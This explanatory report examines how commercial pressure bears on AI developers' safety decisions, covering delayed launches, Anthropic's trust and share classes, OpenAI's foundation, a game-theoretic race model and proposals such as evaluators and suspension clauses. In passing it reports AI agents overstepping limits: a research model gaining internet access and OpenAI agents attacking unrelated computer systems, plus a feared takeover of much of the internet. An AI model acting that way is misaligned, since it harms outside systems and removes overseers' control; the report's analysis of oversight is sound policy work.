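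Both explanations could be true. Automated tests are faster, and a company that releases models more often has less new to test each time. But automation doesn't help much with dangers nobody has thought to test for, the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so there was no clear commitment to weaken, and the commercial explanation comes from anonymous sources.

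The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is somewhat stronger evidence. OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test its models before release. Employees later told the Washington Post that the safety team had to squeeze its tests into about a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI cared about announcing before its rival.

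Google had also promised in 2023 to publish a report on every significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, though the public could already use it. The reason for the delay is unclear. Writing such a report costs Google almost nothing compared with training the model, so any commercial gain must have come from launching sooner.

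Other developers also published safety documents late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one in August. xAI had far fewer business customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so dependence on them is an unlikely explanation for its delays, and it may simply have given safety documentation less priority.

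### When companies gave up time or revenue

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed, including a requirement for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

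OpenAI has not published how much the pauses cost. Eleven days is a noticeable delay in such a close race, though the company could presumably have used some of the idle computers to serve customers. The September pause shows that OpenAI will stop after its containment has failed, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop before anything had gone wrong.

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some of the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) puts the previous model's score at 33%, so customers still got a large improvement. Because anyone can download the model, Moonshot cannot monitor misuse after release and has to rely more on what it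 leaves out of the training data. There is no public estimate of lost sales.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate at the time. Anthropic gave national security as its reason, but the rule also made it harder for Chinese competitors to use Claude to improve their own models, which probably offset part of the loss.

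An earlier decision may have cost Anthropic much more. It finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. Nobody can know how many of ChatGPT's users Claude would have won if it had launched first. But in 2022 Anthropic had almost no customers and no contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity.

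By November 2026 Anthropic had both, and it still paused the general release of new models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is better evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure than the 2022 decision was, although Anthropic's recent share sale made the pause easier to afford. Companies also publicise their sacrifices but not their concessions, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are.

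### The call to slow down together

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized industry leaders' view as "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

Amodei made the fullest case for this view on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two would give researchers time to greatly reduce the danger.

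Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But Amodei said limits on the speed of progress needed coordination between companies, which would let them slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Competition law complicates this plan. Companies say they cannot afford to pause alone. Doing so would carry little legal risk, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare, because it involves no agreement with a competitor. An agreed pause may be riskier. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of competition-law cases could deter companies from cooperating even when the public would benefit.

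Three rivals supported Amodei's call the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, Sam Altman agreed soon after noon, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction that evening. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call was an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour or an election trick.

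*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that others in the industry disagreed openly. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "market forces are already there" and that no new laws were needed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

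In the Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, which is that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026) makes a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow everyone down.

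Business interests explain some of the replies well. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race, and Meta, which was behind, had little to gain if every company kept its current position. They explain less well why Musk and Hassabis agreed, since Musk's company was also behind and Hassabis's parent company can afford a long race better than almost anyone. But agreeing on social media required no sacrifice from them.

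Anthropic partly answered Sacks's dare with its six-week delay in November. That delay doesn't show whether one company could slow down for a year while rivals released several better models.

### A model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) expresses the argument mathematically. Three identical companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each company chooses how to split the rest between the other two. The race starts with a model that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make models safe, and a catastrophe at any company would ruin all three.

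Each company tries to maximise this product:

*chance of no catastrophe* × *discount for waiting* × (*B* + *Πp*)

Here *B* is what each surviving company is worth, *Π* is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and *p* is the company's chance of winning that prize. Arriving early raises *p*. A company one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% when all three are level.

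In Gan's main case, a company that arrives one month sooner gains 2.75% of its expected value, with 0.25% from getting its money earlier and 2.5% from being more likely to win the prize. It must weigh this gain against the extra danger.

Suppose an extra month's delay by all three companies would make each worth 6% more (an invented figure) by reducing the risk of catastrophe. A company that waits alone achieves only a third of that reduction, so it gains 2% but loses 2.75% and has no reason to wait. All three would be better off if they waited together, because nobody's chance of winning would change and each would gain 6% and lose only 0.25%.

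In general, a company in this race will wait alone only if a month's delay by everyone is worth more than about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is worth waiting for anything above 0.25%, a bar 33 times lower. Gan calculates what follows:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
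| A common rule limits delay to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The "about 20 months" comes from putting 35% into Gan's formula for arrival times. When one company gives up nearly all of its capability research, its rivals finish only two months later, because they are still racing each other and each still gains from going faster. The lone pledge achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. If the prize were smaller compared with *B*, rivals could respond to a small cut by speeding up instead.

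In the same model, a short delay only slightly lowers a company's chance of winning. If Anthropic's six-week delay lasted in full until the end of a race between three evenly matched companies, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 31%. This result fits what happened in November better than the claim that one company cannot slow down at all.

Gan's results depend heavily on several assumptions, including that companies would spend 50% of their computing on capability research. He worked out how much the prize must depend on speed for that choice to make sense. The model therefore offers a possible explanation for such a race, but it doesn't show that real companies race for this reason.

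The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller gain than when the chance starts at 75%. If the chance is below about 12%, the assumed race doesn't occur in the model, however strong the competition. The model also assumes that each company picks one level of research and keeps to it, whereas real companies can reward a rival's restraint or respond when a rival speeds up.

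The most important omission for a study of commercial dependence is the money that customers pay during the race. Including it could give companies a reason either to slow down or to race. A company that cuts capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing can raise the share it uses for customers from 45% to 85%. When capacity is scarce, as it was at Anthropic in 2026, that could bring in more revenue and give the company a reason to slow down. But if customers would leave for a rival's newer model, the company would have a reason to race to keep their revenue.

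### Pressure from customers or from rivals?

Customers can put pressure on a company even if it has no rivals. For example, a bank that dislikes a data retention rule can refuse to buy the model. A company with no customers can still feel pressure from rivals, because its researchers may want to build the most powerful AI first or fear what someone else would do with it. Anthropic faced mostly pressure from rivals in 2022, when it held Claude back.

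Pressure from rivals and pressure from customers usually come together, since a rival's better model matters most when customers can switch to it. When companies explained changes to their safety frameworks, they cited other developers and hardly mentioned customers. That is evidence of pressure from rivals, but it is also the explanation that is easier to defend in public. A company can more easily justify weakening a commitment by saying that careless competitors would otherwise lead the field than by saying that large customers wanted a new model sooner.

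The data retention exemption is the clearest case of pressure from customers, because they asked for the change and got it. Competition also played a part, since OpenAI had promised to keep offering what those customers wanted, which made their threat to leave more believable. The GPT-4o launch suggests pressure from rivals more than from customers, who had no obvious reason to need the model one day before Google's conference.

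Public evidence doesn't show whether customer demand or competition led to OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025. Internal launch plans might, if they showed whether managers set a date because a customer was waiting or because a competitor was about to announce something. OpenAI has not published any, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times described the pressure only as competition.

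## How do the companies' legal structures deal with this dependence?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. That law lets their directors turn down revenue for the public's benefit, and shareholders who object will probably lose in court. But it also protects directors who take the revenue, so whether a company will refuse it depends mostly on who chooses the directors and who can replace them.

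### What Delaware law requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can refuse a sale too. Courts seldom second-guess directors who are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest, as long as the decision has some connection to the company's long-term value. For example, a board could hold back a dangerous model because an accident might ruin the company's reputation. It would have more trouble defending a refusal that protected only strangers and was certain to cost shareholders money.

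The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

This standard is equally easy for a board to meet whether it refuses revenue or accepts it. Suppose Anthropic's board is considering a model that would bring in $8 billion a year, about a tenth of the company's run rate in October, but might help criminals. The directors read the safety tests, hear from both sides and vote to withhold it. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with the decision. A shareholder who sued over the danger would have to show the same if the directors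 had read the tests and voted to sell. A judge might intervene if the directors had released the model without looking at the tests.

Directors who own shares usually still count as disinterested. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If withholding a model reduced the share price by 5%, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both sit on the board, would each lose about $1 billion. The statute does not treat that potential loss alone as a conflict of interest.

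Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), a law firm's note, describes another protection for directors. If they have no conflict of interest, failing to balance the three interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so a company's charter can protect them from paying damages for it.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private company needed capital, and a committee of independent directors agreed to borrow it from two existing investors, who could convert the debt into shares. Converting it would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, partly because they thought the committee had not properly looked for a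 better offer.

When directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, they must seek the best value for shareholders, a rule established in the Revlon case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation must keep balancing all three interests even when selling control, and he dismissed the claims. He read the "sound judgment" condition as ruling out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for nothing.

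Simmerman and colleagues' law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its share offering, so it has an interest in presenting the protection as strong. But another firm read the ruling in much the same way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* describes the protection as substantial, though "not a free pass", and advises directors to clearly identify the interests they are weighing. The dispute was about the terms of a financing, and no court seems to have decided yet whether a board gave up too much or too little revenue for its public purpose.

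### Who can sue

Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balance, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) explains. If criminals used a released model to attack a hospital, the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence, but it could not use this statute to argue that the directors had ignored the public.

Shareholders in a private company must together own at least 2% of its shares. For Anthropic, that was about $19 billion worth in May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, a group now needs about 24,000 Anthropic shares.

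The statute does not require these shares to carry votes, so Amazon and Google could sue. A safety charity that raised $2 million to buy shares could also sue, because shareholders can enforce the public part of the balance as well as the financial part. The charity would probably lose against a well-informed board, but if a judge let the case proceed, it might obtain internal launch documents that no outsider would otherwise see.

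The law does little to help shareholders monitor the balance before they sue. A public benefit corporation must report to them at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose, but its own board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring success. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company created the trust to supply some of that accountability.

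### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
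| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because the founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and could give away 98% without losing their say in the Class F share's vote.

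If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split the same way as the Class A votes. A serious quarrel among them would therefore let ordinary shareholders decide general matters, perhaps during a dispute over an expensive delay. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, which would slow down a hostile buyer.

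Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, one of which was empty in October. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Existing trustees choose new ones. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

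The trustees cannot stop a launch themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the directors they elect, or replace them. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. The examples that loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares, and neither is an ordinary product launch. (loops is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.)

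Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. According to loops, the trust fills four of the board's seven seats. It filled the last of the four on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned the following month, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

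For at least four months, then, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of his sister and one investor's representative. Nothing suggests that he did. The trustees could also have filled the seat at any time, so either they saw no urgency or they struggled to find a suitable person. But the majority promised to the trust in the prospectus is of the *authorised* seats, so a vacancy can leave it without a majority of the votes.

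### Who can override the trust?

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. It did not publish the thresholds, and critics replied that without them outsiders could not judge how strong the trust was.

The charter that loops examined contained no such override, and it required the trust's consent to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. So loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

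Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. This fits with an earlier report that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate questions, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed in September.

If Mowshowitz is right, neither Amazon and Google nor the public shareholders can remove the trust on their own initiative, which gives it real protection from investors. The trust is weaker against Anthropic's own leaders, who feel pressure from customers first. Employees are supposed to check the founders, and they may do it well, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also own ordinary shares, and at OpenAI in November 2023 nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

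### OpenAI's foundation

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove every director of the company, OpenAI Group. The foundation therefore has more authority over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's, since the trust chooses only a majority of the directors.

The foundation is less independent than the trust, however. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. To replace the company's board, they would have had to remove themselves. The foundation promised the attorneys general to reduce this overlap within a year.

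OpenAI's foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. A safety delay that took $10 billion off OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $2.6 billion if it still had its original 26% stake. That money is meant for charity, so the loss is harder to dismiss than a founder's would be. Anthropic's trustees can vote for caution without giving up money for charitable work such as medical research.

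The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained several commitments before they allowed OpenAI's restructuring. The most important one here is that on questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule is stricter than the one for Anthropic's directors, who may give shareholders' financial interests little weight but are not required to.

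This rule is stricter than the Delaware statute and comes much closer to requiring a refusal. But someone has to decide which questions are about safety, and a manager could describe the choice of a launch date as commercial. A director could also argue that revenue serves the mission, because OpenAI needs it to train models and the director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI trains them before someone else does.

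The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to add safeguards to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. At the time of the restructuring, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board, though he could attend its meetings. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

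The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, and OpenAI must notify them before making significant changes to its governance. But both are elected officials with many other duties, and they would have to learn about a disputed launch in time to act. No official has comparable powers over Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has no charter of its own to protect a refusal. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware company in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, possibly modelled on a non-profit, but Google ended the talks, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Alphabet's managers can overrule DeepMind's internal safety councils.

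xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC, which reported the change more than a year later. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. The episode shows how little the legal form protects a mission when the person who controls the votes no longer wants it.

### A model worth a tenth of revenue

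Suppose each company's leaders want to withhold a model that would bring in a tenth of its AI revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Managers, or the board if it takes up the question | The same, and the foundation's safety committee can also halt a release | Managers at DeepMind and Alphabet | Musk |
| Who can overrule them? | The trustees, by replacing their directors; by Mowshowitz's reading, also the founders and employees, by overriding the trust | The foundation, by replacing the board | Alphabet's board, and ultimately Page and Brin | Nobody, in practice |
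| Who can sue? | Holders of $2 million in shares | Holders of 2% while it stays private | Any Alphabet shareholder | SpaceX shareholders, though Texas law lets a listed company require up to 3% |
| Who can leave? | Business customers and staff | Subscribers, business customers and staff | Researchers and cloud customers | Researchers and subscribers |

Lawsuits are the smallest threat in each of these cases. At OpenAI, a suit over lost revenue would almost certainly fail if the board had treated the decision as a safety matter, because its directors would not have been allowed to consider that revenue. Even a suit by an Alphabet shareholder would probably fail, since the company could argue that avoiding an accident protects its other businesses.

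The structures differ more when someone inside the company disagrees. Suppose the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust vote to withhold a model and the other three, including both Amodeis, vote to sell it. The model stays off the market, and the founders' 50.1% does not let them dismiss the four. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote is tied at three to three, and Dario Amodei can launch the model if the old tie-breaking rule still applies. At OpenAI, four directors who voted the same way would keep their seats only as long as the foundation supported them.

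None of these documents can stop a customer from leaving or postpone Anthropic's payments for computing. Alphabet has no special legal protection for a cautious decision, but it could withhold the model most easily because its advertising revenue would still cover its costs.

### Do these structures drift towards profit?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article, argues that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not stop them from gradually putting profit ahead of their missions. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 to describe how a company can abandon its scruples even if every shareholder wants it to keep them.

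Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it withholds a dangerous model. A buyer who intends to release the model offers $110 per share. Each shareholder would accept $15 less per share to keep the model off the market, so in a collective vote they would reject the offer. But each of them decides alone whether to sell. A shareholder with a tiny stake cannot affect the outcome and gains $10 per share by accepting. If everyone reasons this way, the buyer gets the company and releases the model, which none of the shareholders wanted.

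The founders' share and the trust now block this route at Anthropic, and the foundation blocks it at OpenAI. The article came out in April 2025, before either company adopted its present arrangements, so part of the criticism is out of date. The same reasoning still applies to employees and customers, who can leave without a vote. One engineer who moves to a faster rival, or one customer who switches to a newer model, has almost no effect on whether the cautious company survives. But if enough of them leave, its directors may have to choose between the mission and the company's survival, however secure their seats are.

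Mowshowitz's objection is about the people in charge. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over then. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him, because none of the four made their name in AI safety, even though the prospectus lists it first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to have expertise. An experienced outsider can still ask why a launch cannot wait, but one who cannot judge the technical answer has to rely on somebody who can, and most such people work for Anthropic or its competitors.

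Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Directors who believe this will find it hard to treat a delay as merely lost revenue, and they could approve almost any risky step in the name of the company's mission.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It declined to comment when Reuters asked about its structure. OpenAI maintains that its restructuring left the foundation in control. Neither company seems to have replied directly to the Harvard Law Review article.

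The founders' control may have made Anthropic's November pause easier, since no group of shareholders could have voted them out for it. That control would protect them just as well if they launched something reckless.

Hardly anyone has used the formal checks, so there is little evidence of how they work. Anthropic's trustees have elected directors, but there seems to be no public record of them removing one or opposing a launch. Amodei announced the November pause, and nothing published suggests that the trustees asked for it. At OpenAI, the head of the safety team explained why GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready, and the foundation's safety committee is not known to have halted a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". By that standard, managers at both companies have shown that they can stop a release, but the trustees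 and the foundation have not yet shown that they can overrule them.

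## What would make it easier for a company to turn revenue down?

A company whose board votes to withhold a model still has to pay for its computers, and its customers can still leave. The proposals below would make such a decision less costly or easier to defend.

| Proposal | Dependence it would loosen | Who could start it alone |
|---|---|---|
| More varied customers | On customers who would all leave for the same reason | A developer |
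| Cash reserve | On this quarter's sales and on new investors | A developer with money to spare |
| Deferrable computing contracts | On cloud providers | Nobody, since the supplier must agree |
| Safety-suspension clauses | On business customers | A developer, in its standard terms |
| Decision records and checking times | On buyers and investors who see only the delay | A developer |
| Embedded evaluators | On buyers and investors who doubt the company's word | A developer with a willing evaluator |
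| Common limits and laws | On customers who could switch to a faster rival | A government, within its borders |
| Compulsory insurance | On shareholders who bear only part of a disaster | A government |
| Licensed private inspectors | On customers who want an exception | A government |
| Safety terms in public purchasing | None, but a government customer would ask for caution | Any public buyer |

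### Inside the company

Having more customers reduces the revenue a company loses from a safety delay only if those customers react to the delay differently. A hospital that spent a year approving one version of a model is very unlikely to switch when a rival launches a new one, while a coding company can switch the same afternoon. But hospitals are also slow to sign up, and Anthropic has no good solution to this while its computing bill is due to grow beyond its present revenue.

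A cash reserve would work faster. Suppose Anthropic set aside $12.5 billion, about 5% of what it had after its share sale, and promised to spend it only on replacing income lost to safety delays. At October's pace, a delay that cut revenue by a tenth would cost about $6.8 billion a year after savings on serving customers, so the reserve would last 22 months. A company short of cash could still break the promise, but everyone would know if it had published the rule and the balance.

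Computing contracts could let a developer pay a fee to postpone delivery by, say, six months, which would suit a delay better than giving up the computers. The supplier would charge little for this right while other customers were queuing for capacity and a lot when they weren't. Because the developer would most want to postpone when there was no queue, it would have to buy the right years ahead. Amazon and Google might agree more readily than most suppliers, since they also own shares in Anthropic.

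### Do customer contracts already allow a safety suspension?

Delaying a new model rarely breaks a contract, because developers don't normally promise a future model by a fixed date. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder.

Anthropic's 2025 standard commercial terms allowed it to suspend service if it reasonably believed there was a risk to the service, if a customer broke certain rules, or if the law prohibited the service. They also ruled out compensation for the customer's losses. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 were broader and allowed suspension to prevent a credible risk of harm to any third party. So standard terms already give the companies most of the contractual freedom they need to turn revenue down. Anthropic's wording is less clear, since "a risk to the service" suggests an attack on its computers more than a model that turns out to be dangerous. Both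 companies may have changed their terms since, and the contracts that large customers negotiate are mostly private.

A new contract clause could settle who pays when a company withdraws a model. Suppose a customer has promised to spend $10 million a year and Anthropic withdraws the model for eight weeks. If the clause extends the contract by eight weeks, Anthropic receives about $1.5 million later rather than losing it.

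Some buyers would refuse such a clause because they cannot tolerate interruptions. Others might suspect that the developer would use safety as an excuse to cut off a competitor. Anthropic cut off Windsurf in 2025, though for openly commercial reasons. The clause could address both worries by requiring the developer to suspend the model for every customer at once and keep an older one running.

### Letting outsiders see the decision

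Customers can see that a model is late, but not whether the delay was justified. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record each important decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The developer would add the outcome later. A public summary would name the decision-maker, while an outside supervisor kept the names of those who objected. A manager tempted to override a warning to meet a launch date would know that the summary would name them.

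For each new generation of models, they also want to know how long it takes from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and how long an independent team needs to finish a review whose contents were fixed in advance. They admit that neither figure shows that a model is safe, but together the figures could reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before answering serious questions about the last. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, so a six-week delay that began in May would have ended too soon.

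Any developer could publish all this next week without slowing down, so the idea is easy to adopt. But publication alone gives nobody the power to stop anything, and companies would have a strong incentive to make the figures look better than they are. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that it is only a first step, and that it pays off commercially only if buyers, insurers and shareholders ask for the answers. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal.

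Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to using them in September. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started and would publish its results. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

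METR soon published an unwelcome report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November, less than two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025. It separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

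Altman committed OpenAI to the same step in September. There seems to be no public account yet of evaluators working inside OpenAI on those terms.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that supervisors can do more than report. They can issue increasingly strong orders, up to freezing a product, and a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay evaluators through a shared fund and sign a contract giving a named outsider the power to halt very large training runs, releases above a stated capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a test environment. To protect the first developers to sign, these powers would take effect only once enough others had signed.

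A developer could still leave the contract if stopping threatened years of work, which is why, according to the paper, legislation is likely to follow. But legal powers can also go unused. Switzerland's financial supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Rules that bind rivals too

A developer that delays a new model loses the extra money some customers would have spent on it, and loses other customers to rivals' newer models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first loss is $20 million and the second is $100 million. If a rule made every rival wait too, customers would have no newer model to leave for, and the cost of the delay would fall from $120 million to $20 million. The rule would save the developer less if it left some rivals out. For example, American companies bound by an American rule could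 still lose customers to Chinese developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence binds rivals equally, but only to be checked. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each promised four layers of checks:

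1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The Accord sets no penalties, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. It has since gained deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

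Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both pieces are by people whose firms sell audits and might gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but they are right that a developer in a hurry will prefer an auditor who finishes quickly.

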